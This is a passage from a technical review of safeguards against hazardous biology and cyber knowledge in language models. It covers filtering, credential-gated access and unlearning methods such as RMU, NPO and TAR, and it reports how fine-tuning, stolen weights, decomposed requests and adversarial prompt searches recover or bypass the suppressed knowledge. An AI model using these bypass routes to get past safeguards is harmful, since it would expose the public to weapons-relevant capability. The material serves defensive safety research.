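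The strength of this objection depends partly on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic doubts that it does for novel weapons, writing in its February report that it is hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the AI-assisted risks. Even if OpenAI is right about the benefits, they come mostly from models used by expert teams. A chatbot for the general public could do without much of the same knowledge, as long as removing it avoided the damage to ordinary virology knowledge seen in Li and colleagues' experiment.

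Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted a version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train a second model, and Anthropic considers the cost prohibitive for the largest models. A developer that uses classifiers can instead exempt approved users. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one major life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and exempted a few hundred other people, in addition to a service for users with US security clearances. Removable modules might let a single trained model serve both vetted users and everyone else, but Anthropic has not used them in any production model.

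Refusals and classifiers are also much easier to correct than removal. Claude Opus 5.5's unnecessary blocks, for example, dropped within a week. A developer that filters out too much immunology, or too little toxicology, may have to repeat an expensive training run. That is a good reason not to use removal for borderline subjects, where the right policy is uncertain and likely to change.

The objection that removal is hard to reverse is weaker for a small core of knowledge that almost no legitimate user needs, because the developer would rarely want to restore it. Removal also helps if a company leaves a classifier off by mistake, since the model still won't have the knowledge.

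### Access for verified users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that removal and refusals both neglect the most useful information, which is who is asking. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but someone else could use it as one step in a harmful project. Unlearning treats both people alike. Refusal training and classifiers can respond to context, but they mostly rely on what the user types, and a malicious user can lie.

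An attacker can break a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. Refusing the original request achieves little if the AI system answers each of these questions, but refusing them all blocks legitimate research.

Wybitul proposes that developers and subject experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user must give for each one. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and checks the user's credentials. If the user lacks the right credentials, the system refuses and explains which check to complete. In uncertain cases, the system could answer but keep a more detailed record.

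If the checks are strict enough, this adds an option for requests that a model already refuses and takes nothing away. But it burdens honest users who ask questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. The burden would be uneven, because an infectious disease researcher might encounter the rule every day while most people would never notice it.

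Linking requests to real identities also risks surveillance, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. No experiments have tested the proposal, and Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may not divide neatly into restricted and unrestricted pieces.

Developers have since adopted parts of the idea. In November 2025, Anthropic began exempting only those employees of a large organisation who could show a need, instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the latest version of its life-sciences model.

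Verifying users works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who steals the weights bypasses verification, and a company that checks the credentials of everyone who downloads an open-weight model can't stop them from passing on copies. People who would have failed verification can then use any dangerous knowledge left in the model.

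## How unlearning changes a trained model

Unlearning aims to reduce the dangerous knowledge stored in a model's weights. The surest way to remove the influence of a set of documents on a model is to train a new one without them, but that means repeating weeks or months of pretraining. Unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model. Most use a forget set, which contains text about the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which contains text about what the model should keep. The methods differ mainly in what they train the model to do with the forget set.

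Li and colleagues published RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) alongside WMDP in 2024. Much of the later work on removing dangerous knowledge modifies RMU or compares new methods with it.

### RMU's two-part loss

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers that has a direction and a length. RMU trains the model to replace the vectors at one chosen layer with noise on forget text and to keep them unchanged on retain text.

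Training adjusts the weights to minimise a number called the loss. RMU's loss has a forget part and a retain part:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

- $x_f$ and $x_r$ are passages from the forget set and the retain set, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths in tokens. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over passages.
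- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at the chosen layer of the model in training. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the vector for the same token in an untouched copy of the original model.
- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, which the developer draws once before training and never changes.
- $c$ sets how long the target vector is.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between two vectors.
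- $\alpha$ sets how much the retain part counts relative to the forget part.

The forget part is smallest when every token in a dangerous passage produces the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The later layers then receive nearly identical input whatever the passage contains, which gives them little information about its content. The retain part is zero when the model processes ordinary text exactly as it did before. For Yi-34B, Li and colleagues chose layer 15, set $c$ to 300 and $\alpha$ to 350, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

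An earlier version of the method steered the model's activation vectors towards a direction associated with a novice's answers. Li and colleagues then found by experiment that the method worked because it made the vectors longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so they chose a random one.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) theorized that noise at the chosen layer makes the model's scores for the next token more random, so the model has low confidence in any continuation and writes something wrong or meaningless. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where the original vectors can be longer than $c$ and training then fails to bring them to the target. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, avoids this by making the target's length a multiple of the original vector's length.

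### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions themselves out of the training. Their biology forget set consisted of papers that the question writers had drawn on, and their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia articles. Besides Yi-34B, they treated two other open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, with these results:

| Test | Zephyr-7B (%) | Mixtral-8x7B (%) |
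|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The models could still hold a conversation. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational quality, the largest drop among the three models was from 7.33 to 7.10.

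At the time, this was a large improvement on the alternatives. Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. The best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and the three cut the MMLU score by 6.9 to 17.4 points. The comparison probably overstates RMU's advantage somewhat, because two of the three methods were designed for image classifiers.

These results come from older models, and tests on newer ones have given conflicting results. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU lowered the model's WMDP score to 27%, close to guessing, and the model scored 60% on MMLU. But *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) found that RMU did almost nothing to three of the four models tested. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines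 forgetting and general knowledge, RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but left Llama 3.1 at 0.29 and Qwen2.5 at 0.30, and moved Olmo 3 only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Tuning may explain much of this disagreement. Atil and colleagues found that the best value of $\alpha$ varies substantially between models, and Fan and colleagues searched for good settings before comparing methods. Atil and colleagues also built a version of RMU that adjusts $\alpha$ during training and compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths. It got the best score on three of the models and zero on Llama 3.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another without new tuning and testing.

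### Damage to nearby subjects

These two models also lost knowledge of ordinary virology, RMU's main side effect, and all three models lost much of their knowledge of computer security. Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Scores in college biology and college computer science fell much less, so the damage was concentrated in subjects that closely resemble the forget set.

The retain set helps to explain this, because general encyclopedia articles give the model little information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the forget domain retaught the model some of the removed knowledge. A developer using RMU therefore has to choose between protecting neighbouring subjects and thoroughly removing the dangerous knowledge.

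Removing one subject can also reduce a model's knowledge of related subjects, by amounts that vary widely. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing international and professional law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%.

The WMDP Benchmark used RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. As a result, scores on the WMDP chemistry questions stayed at 45.8% for Zephyr-7B and went from 55.2% to 54.7% for Mixtral. RMU's published results therefore don't show how well it would work on chemical weapons knowledge.

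Multiple-choice averages also miss damage triggered by particular words. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the model's internal activity is distorted for every token that follows. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, showed that a single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. A student who mentions a pathogen while asking about the history of public health might get nonsense back.

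Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. In unlearning, the developer plants the trigger by accident, because the training links words in the forget set to noise. They reduced the problem by adding a little random noise to the model's activity on retain text during unlearning, which taught the model to work normally despite small disturbances.

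One practical advantage of unlearning over filtering is that the developer still has the original model. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Those users would then avoid the side effects of unlearning.

### Gradient difference

An older family of methods works on the model's predictions instead of its internal activity. In ordinary training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and each step lowers it. Gradient ascent reverses this on forget text: each step raises the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. *TOFU* (2024), which tests whether models can forget facts about invented authors, gives the combined loss as

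$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $L(S_F, w)$ for its average prediction loss on the forget set and $L(S_R, w)$ for its average loss on the retain set. Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole expression raises the first loss while lowering the second.

This method's weakness is that the forget loss has no upper limit. A model can always become worse at predicting a passage, so training keeps changing the model after the knowledge is gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". When they used gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general performance dropped quickly to zero and it produced gibberish. Adding the retain term did not reliably prevent the decline. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found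 no consistent pattern in when to stop.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this collapse. It adapts a technique that developers use to make chatbots more helpful, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each item in the forget set as a rejected answer and does without a preferred one. Its loss is

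$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the forget set and $y$ is the answer to be forgotten. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget set. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally, but it can't fall below zero.

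Because of this limit, NPO pushes less hard against an answer as that answer becomes less likely. At the start, it pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, once an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push is only about 2% as strong. Smaller values of $\beta$ make NPO behave more like gradient ascent. In a simplified mathematical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the original weights in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO does so only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

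On TOFU, NPO combined with a retain loss was the first method to make a model forget half or more of the data reasonably well. Earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. But TOFU's facts are easier to remove than biology knowledge. They concern 200 fictitious people, and the model learns them by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, so they have few connections to the rest of what it knows.

NPO did worse on dangerous biology. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the WMDP score to 28%, almost the same as RMU, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU.

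Fan and colleagues then had the models write their own answers to the WMDP questions, and used another model to judge whether each reply contained the right information. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU, 3% after gradient difference and 2% after NPO. Gradient difference and NPO look more thorough by this measure, but the replies after NPO were often not language, because it had lowered the model's scores for all four options together and left malformed text as the most likely output. Replies after RMU were sometimes garbled too, but RMU did less harm to other skills, and Fan and colleagues judged that it best balanced forgetting and usefulness overall.

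RMU's 16% is also a reason for caution about the usual multiple-choice test. After RMU, the model scored close to guessing on that test, but some of its written answers were still correct.

### Whether RMU erases or obstructs

Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than hide knowledge. Simple detectors found almost no trace of the knowledge in the model's internal activity. They also ran an automated search for text that, added to a prompt, would get the model to answer. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. But they tested only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. In a broader comparison, Fan and colleagues found that RMU and its relatives were generally more vulnerable to such attacks than methods like NPO, perhaps because NPO damages the model's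 ability to write anything.

The detector result is also weaker evidence of erasure than it seems, because RMU's noise may only mask the signal. Most layers keep their original weights, so they could still hold knowledge that the model can't use while the noise scrambles their input.

Closer study of an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B supports much of this explanation. When asked about hazardous biology, the model wrote stray words and blank lines. When researchers cancelled the added noise, it wrote coherent sentences again. This also closed about 71% of the gap in WMDP biology scores between the treated and original models, and about 45% of the gap in cybersecurity. Most of the effect on biology was therefore shallow, because the knowledge remained in the model and was only obscured by noise. The rest of the gap suggests a deeper change, possibly because RMU reuses parts of the network that once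 helped to answer such questions. Early attempts to confirm this reuse were inconclusive.

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random target direction with directions that correspond to recognisable concepts. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random direction and to 28.2% with a direction associated with truthful answers. With the truthfulness direction, the model also did better on a test of truthfulness. If very different targets suppress the knowledge almost equally well, the suppression probably comes from overwriting the activity the model needs rather than from finding and deleting particular facts.

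The choice of target can also affect unrelated tasks. When Dang and colleagues steered the forget text towards positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B's success at recognising negative text fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. A developer who checked only dangerous knowledge and general exam scores could easily miss this change.

Dang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to NPO and conclude that both kinds of method "hide rather than erase target knowledge". They show mathematically that adding random noise to a model's activity raises its expected loss on the forget text, which NPO does directly. But their derivation assumes the noise is small, and RMU's noise works partly because it is large, so the two methods may be less alike in practice than in theory.

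### Unlearning or a strong refusal

If RMU mainly detects a dangerous subject and then disrupts the answer, it resembles refusal training in leaving the knowledge in place. Responding to the finding that much of RMU's effect was shallow, one of its developers was unsure whether to call it unlearning or a robust form of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be a better description. That name comes from a later extension of RMU to other kinds of harm, which interrupts the model's processing when it begins to produce harmful content.

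Some unlearning methods are also very close to refusal training in practice. Fan and colleagues' survey includes a family of methods that train the model to answer "I don't know", or something similar, to questions from the forget set. Dang and colleagues' 2026 paper mentions ReVa, a variant of RMU that replaces the random direction with one associated with refusal. Such a model would be easier to use than one that produces nonsense, because a researcher would know why the answer was missing.

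A model trained to refuse can process a dangerous question normally and then decline it, so a prompt that avoids the refusal may get a complete answer. RMU instead disrupts the processing itself, which leaves less to recover with a clever prompt. It restricts capability for someone who can only send prompts, but calling it removal is much harder to justify when someone can alter the weights.

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for models that a developer runs on its own computers. If a customer's fine-tuning brings dangerous knowledge back, the developer can apply RMU again before making the new version available. The developer cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Li and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from the threat they addressed, and their test showed that RMU could not prevent it from restoring cybersecurity knowledge.

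## Whether unlearned knowledge stays gone after fine-tuning

RMU failed to keep cybersecurity knowledge out after fine-tuning, and researchers have since run relearning tests on many other methods, mostly with models of about seven or eight billion weights. In most of these tests, a small amount of fine-tuning brought back much of the removed knowledge.

### What a relearning test can prove

If an unlearned model's biology score rises after a tester fine-tunes it on biology papers, the training may have restored access to knowledge still in the weights, or the model may have learned biology again from the papers. Only restored access counts against the unlearning method, because any model can learn from new text.

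In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether fine-tuning teaches a model the unlearned facts again or restores access to facts still in its weights. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place. They then fine-tune it on four-fifths of the facts and ask about the remaining fifth. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the held-out facts, so if the model now answers correctly, those facts were still in the weights.

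Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second model that learned from text giving the year as 1949. If unlearning really removed this fact, the two models' final weights would not differ in any predictable way. In mathematical terms,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer to the question, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning process, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as an estimate.

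The test works when a method suppresses a whole subject at once, because fine-tuning the model on part of the subject then restores the rest. A method that suppressed each fact in a different part of the network might pass without erasing anything, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. The test also suits separate facts better than skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

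### The first results, from 2024

Deeb and Roger applied three methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts included dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

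The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%. Under the guessing formula, that would correspond to recovering about 80% of the knowledge.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU strongly enough to collapse the model's general knowledge, fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates. Unlearning lasted better for invented birthdays that the model had just learned by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Tests such as TOFU, which also use invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

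In the same year, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared unlearning with refusal training on the same subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which was designed to exclude the knowledge being tested. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| Safeguard | WMDP biology before fine-tuning (%) | After ten unrelated examples (%) |
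|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 |

General knowledge scores fell by less than two points. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the RMU model had regained more of its score than the refusal-trained model, which undermined the main argument for using unlearning on open-weight models. After 1,000 examples, all three models had recovered completely.

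These results come from models that are now small and old, and later work complicates them. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned an RMU model on 500 passages of general encyclopedia text, and its biology score rose only from about 29% to 32%, while an NPO model's score rose from 30% to 60%. But fine-tuning the RMU model on 50 passages from the biology forget set raised its score to 64%, within a point of the original model's. RMU's durability therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning text, and a test that uses only one kind of text can overstate or understate it.

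### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the safeguard itself harder to undo. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), makes simulated fine-tuning part of the developer's own training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then simulates an attempt to recover the knowledge, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the model's weights so that similar attempts will do worse. It repeats this cycle hundreds of times, minimising

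$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works after that fine-tuning. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still handles ordinary text well, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts.

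The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affected how long the model resisted fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for large errors on dangerous text, it resisted only the first few steps. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead made it resist throughout the simulated attempt. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 other safeguards, averaged over up to 26 different attempts to undo it.

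TAR did much worse in a broader comparison in February 2026. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defences, most of them unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each model under several settings and counted the steps until it passed 60% on WMDP biology, stopping after about 510 steps. All ten defences failed under at least one setting. The table gives some of the results.

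| Model | Score at the start (%) | Result under the gentlest setting | Fewest steps to pass 60% under any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2 | Passed 60% after about 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6% after 510 steps | 40 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 44.4% after 510 steps | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 |

Under four of the five settings, TAR took roughly three to seven times as many steps as the model with no unlearning, but the average never exceeded about 130 steps. A tester who used only the fifth and gentlest setting would have concluded that TAR was almost unbreakable.

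The comparison doesn't show how much knowledge each method had merely hidden. Even the model with no unlearning had to improve from 48% to 60%, so some of the improvement must have come from new learning or from practice with the test. Deeb and Roger's design is better for measuring this, while step counts are more useful for estimating how much work a safeguard adds for someone trying to undo it.

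Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, which makes further training so unstable that the model breaks down. It stopped ordinary fine-tuning, but it was designed to obstruct harmless fine-tuning too. They then proved that a sufficiently skilled attacker can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own. The effort the attacker needs grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence.

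### Safety and capability together

A model can also resist relearning because it can no longer learn or do much of anything. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore track safety and general capability throughout fine-tuning. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. At each step $t$, they multiply the two:

$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t).$$

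A model with 30% on WMDP biology and 60% on the general tests would score (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. If fine-tuning raised its biology score to 60% without changing its general ability, this would fall to 0.24. The final measure, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of this score over 500 fine-tuning steps, estimated from a check every 100 steps and reported on the same scale of 0 to 1. A model whose biology score stays low for 400 steps therefore gets a higher result than one whose biology score rises after 50, even if both end with the same scores.

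TAR came last of the 11 models, scoring 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. Its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability only 0.144. That safety score means about 8% accuracy on four-option questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers and was safe mainly because it was broken.

The other rankings are harder to interpret. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that gap is too small to mean much. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, had the highest score, 0.358. A model that had little biology knowledge to begin with also scores as safe, so the measure is most informative when testers compare the same model with and without a defence.

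### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

If the problem is knowledge left in the old weights, a developer could start again with new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* through distillation, training a student model to imitate another model's outputs.

A model's weights can retain knowledge that no longer shows in its outputs, as Lee and colleagues found in a small experiment. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on text in both languages. By any test of behaviour, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only one. A model that started from random weights and was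 trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean only about as fast as a model that had never seen it. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced Korean with multiplication and division.

In practice, a developer has no perfect model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first, then distilled the result into a student model that started with random weights. The student learned the wanted behaviour from the teacher's outputs, while the suppressed knowledge stayed in the teacher's weights. In the best cases, the student relearned that knowledge almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Its resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU damaged the arithmetic model's wanted skills more than another method did, and the resulting student was less resistant.

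Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them through distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. With $\alpha$ at 0, the weights stay as they were. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, the student starts from scratch. Higher values of $\alpha$ generally remove more of the hidden knowledge but require more repair.

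In language and arithmetic tests on small models, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, but the evidence that it can match retraining does not cover dangerous biology. For a large developer, 60% of the computing needed for retraining is still a great deal. The method makes most economic sense for companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since they could add unlearning before that step.

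### Changing the minor components

Other researchers have tried to make the original weights harder to restore. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined where unlearning changes a model's internal activity. They used principal component analysis, which splits the activity into directions, called components, and ranks them by how much the activity varies along each one. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and reflect patterns that many texts share, while many minor components carry details more specific to individual texts.

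Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, Xiao and colleagues estimated the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along component $k$ as

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T_r$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps for the same degree of recovery.

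Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves out the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss, so that more of the change from training occurs in the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's held-out design on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU. Besides RMU, they used MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of the layers thought to store facts, and an earlier technique called CIR, which filters the dominant components out of each training update.

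| Method | MMLU (%) | Biology after unlearning (%) | Held-out biology after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last row is among the best published results for unlearning. After fine-tuning, the model scored close to guessing on held-out biology, and its general knowledge score had fallen by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone lowered the biology score after fine-tuning by only about one point, and adding MCU to CIR lowered the score three points further than CIR alone. On cybersecurity, the same combination left the score at 31.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone.

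Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits on two other open-weight models. However, the theory behind MCU assumes a simplified form of training, and the paper leaves attacks through prompts to future work. Rosati and colleagues' comparison included neither CIR nor MCU, which are newer than most of the defences it covered.

### Making the ground flat

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's error on the training text. After unlearning, a few steps can bring the error on dangerous text back down if small changes to the weights reduce it sharply, but each step achieves little if such changes barely affect it.

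One family of methods therefore looks for weights in a flat region, where small changes barely affect what the model has forgotten. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Xiao and colleagues found that SAM improved resistance to relearning inconsistently and often reduced general ability. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, NPO with SAM passed 60% after 43 steps under its worst setting, compared with 40 steps for NPO alone.

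In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate version called BECON, which flattens the loss landscape for harmful text and also makes it curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. Uneven curvature slows training because a step size that is safe in the steepest direction makes little progress in the shallow ones. The mathematics suggests that uneven curvature is not enough by itself, since a model on a steep slope can still improve quickly.

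For unlearning, they combined BECON with NPO on Zephyr-7B and measured

$$\text{unlearning effectiveness} = 1 - \text{accuracy on WMDP biology}.$$

With NPO alone, effectiveness began at 0.74, or 26% accuracy, which is almost exactly what guessing would give. After fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set, effectiveness fell to 0.37, or 63% accuracy. Tian and Zhou put the original Zephyr-7B at about 65%, so NPO had lost nearly all its effect. With BECON, effectiveness after the same 60 samples was 0.64, or 36% accuracy. By the guessing formula, the fine-tuned model answered about 51% of the questions without guessing when unlearned with NPO alone, and about 15% with BECON.

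That is a large gain, but the test was short and took its training samples from the forget set, so it can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it anew. Nguyen and colleagues ran a longer test of whether BECON could protect a different model's refusal training. After five passes through a set of harmful examples, only 1% of that model's replies to malicious prompts were harmful. After 100 passes, 52.5% were harmful, close to the 54.9% for TAR. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

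Making unlearning resist relearning can also reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods after tuning them to remove WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge equally well. Zephyr-7B scored 41.4% on MMLU after one method designed to resist relearning and 53.5% after another. The original model scored about 58% in Li and colleagues' tests.

A model that resists all new training is also much less useful to people who fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage to unlearning that is meant to avoid this problem. When used with RMU on a model with three billion weights, the extra stage reduced how much WMDP knowledge returned after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and it made the model better at learning to sort news articles. If the result holds for larger models, developers may be able to make unlearning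 durable and still let users adapt the model.

### Why gains shrink under stronger tests

A method that only slows relearning will look best in a short test. Tian and Zhou's method extends RMU by identifying the parts of the network most involved in dangerous text and making the unlearning withstand disturbances there. After ten samples of fine-tuning, their model scored 33% on WMDP biology, compared with 48% for RMU. After 50 samples, their model scored 58% and RMU 64%. The advantage shrank from 15 points to six, and both models were approaching the original model's 65%.

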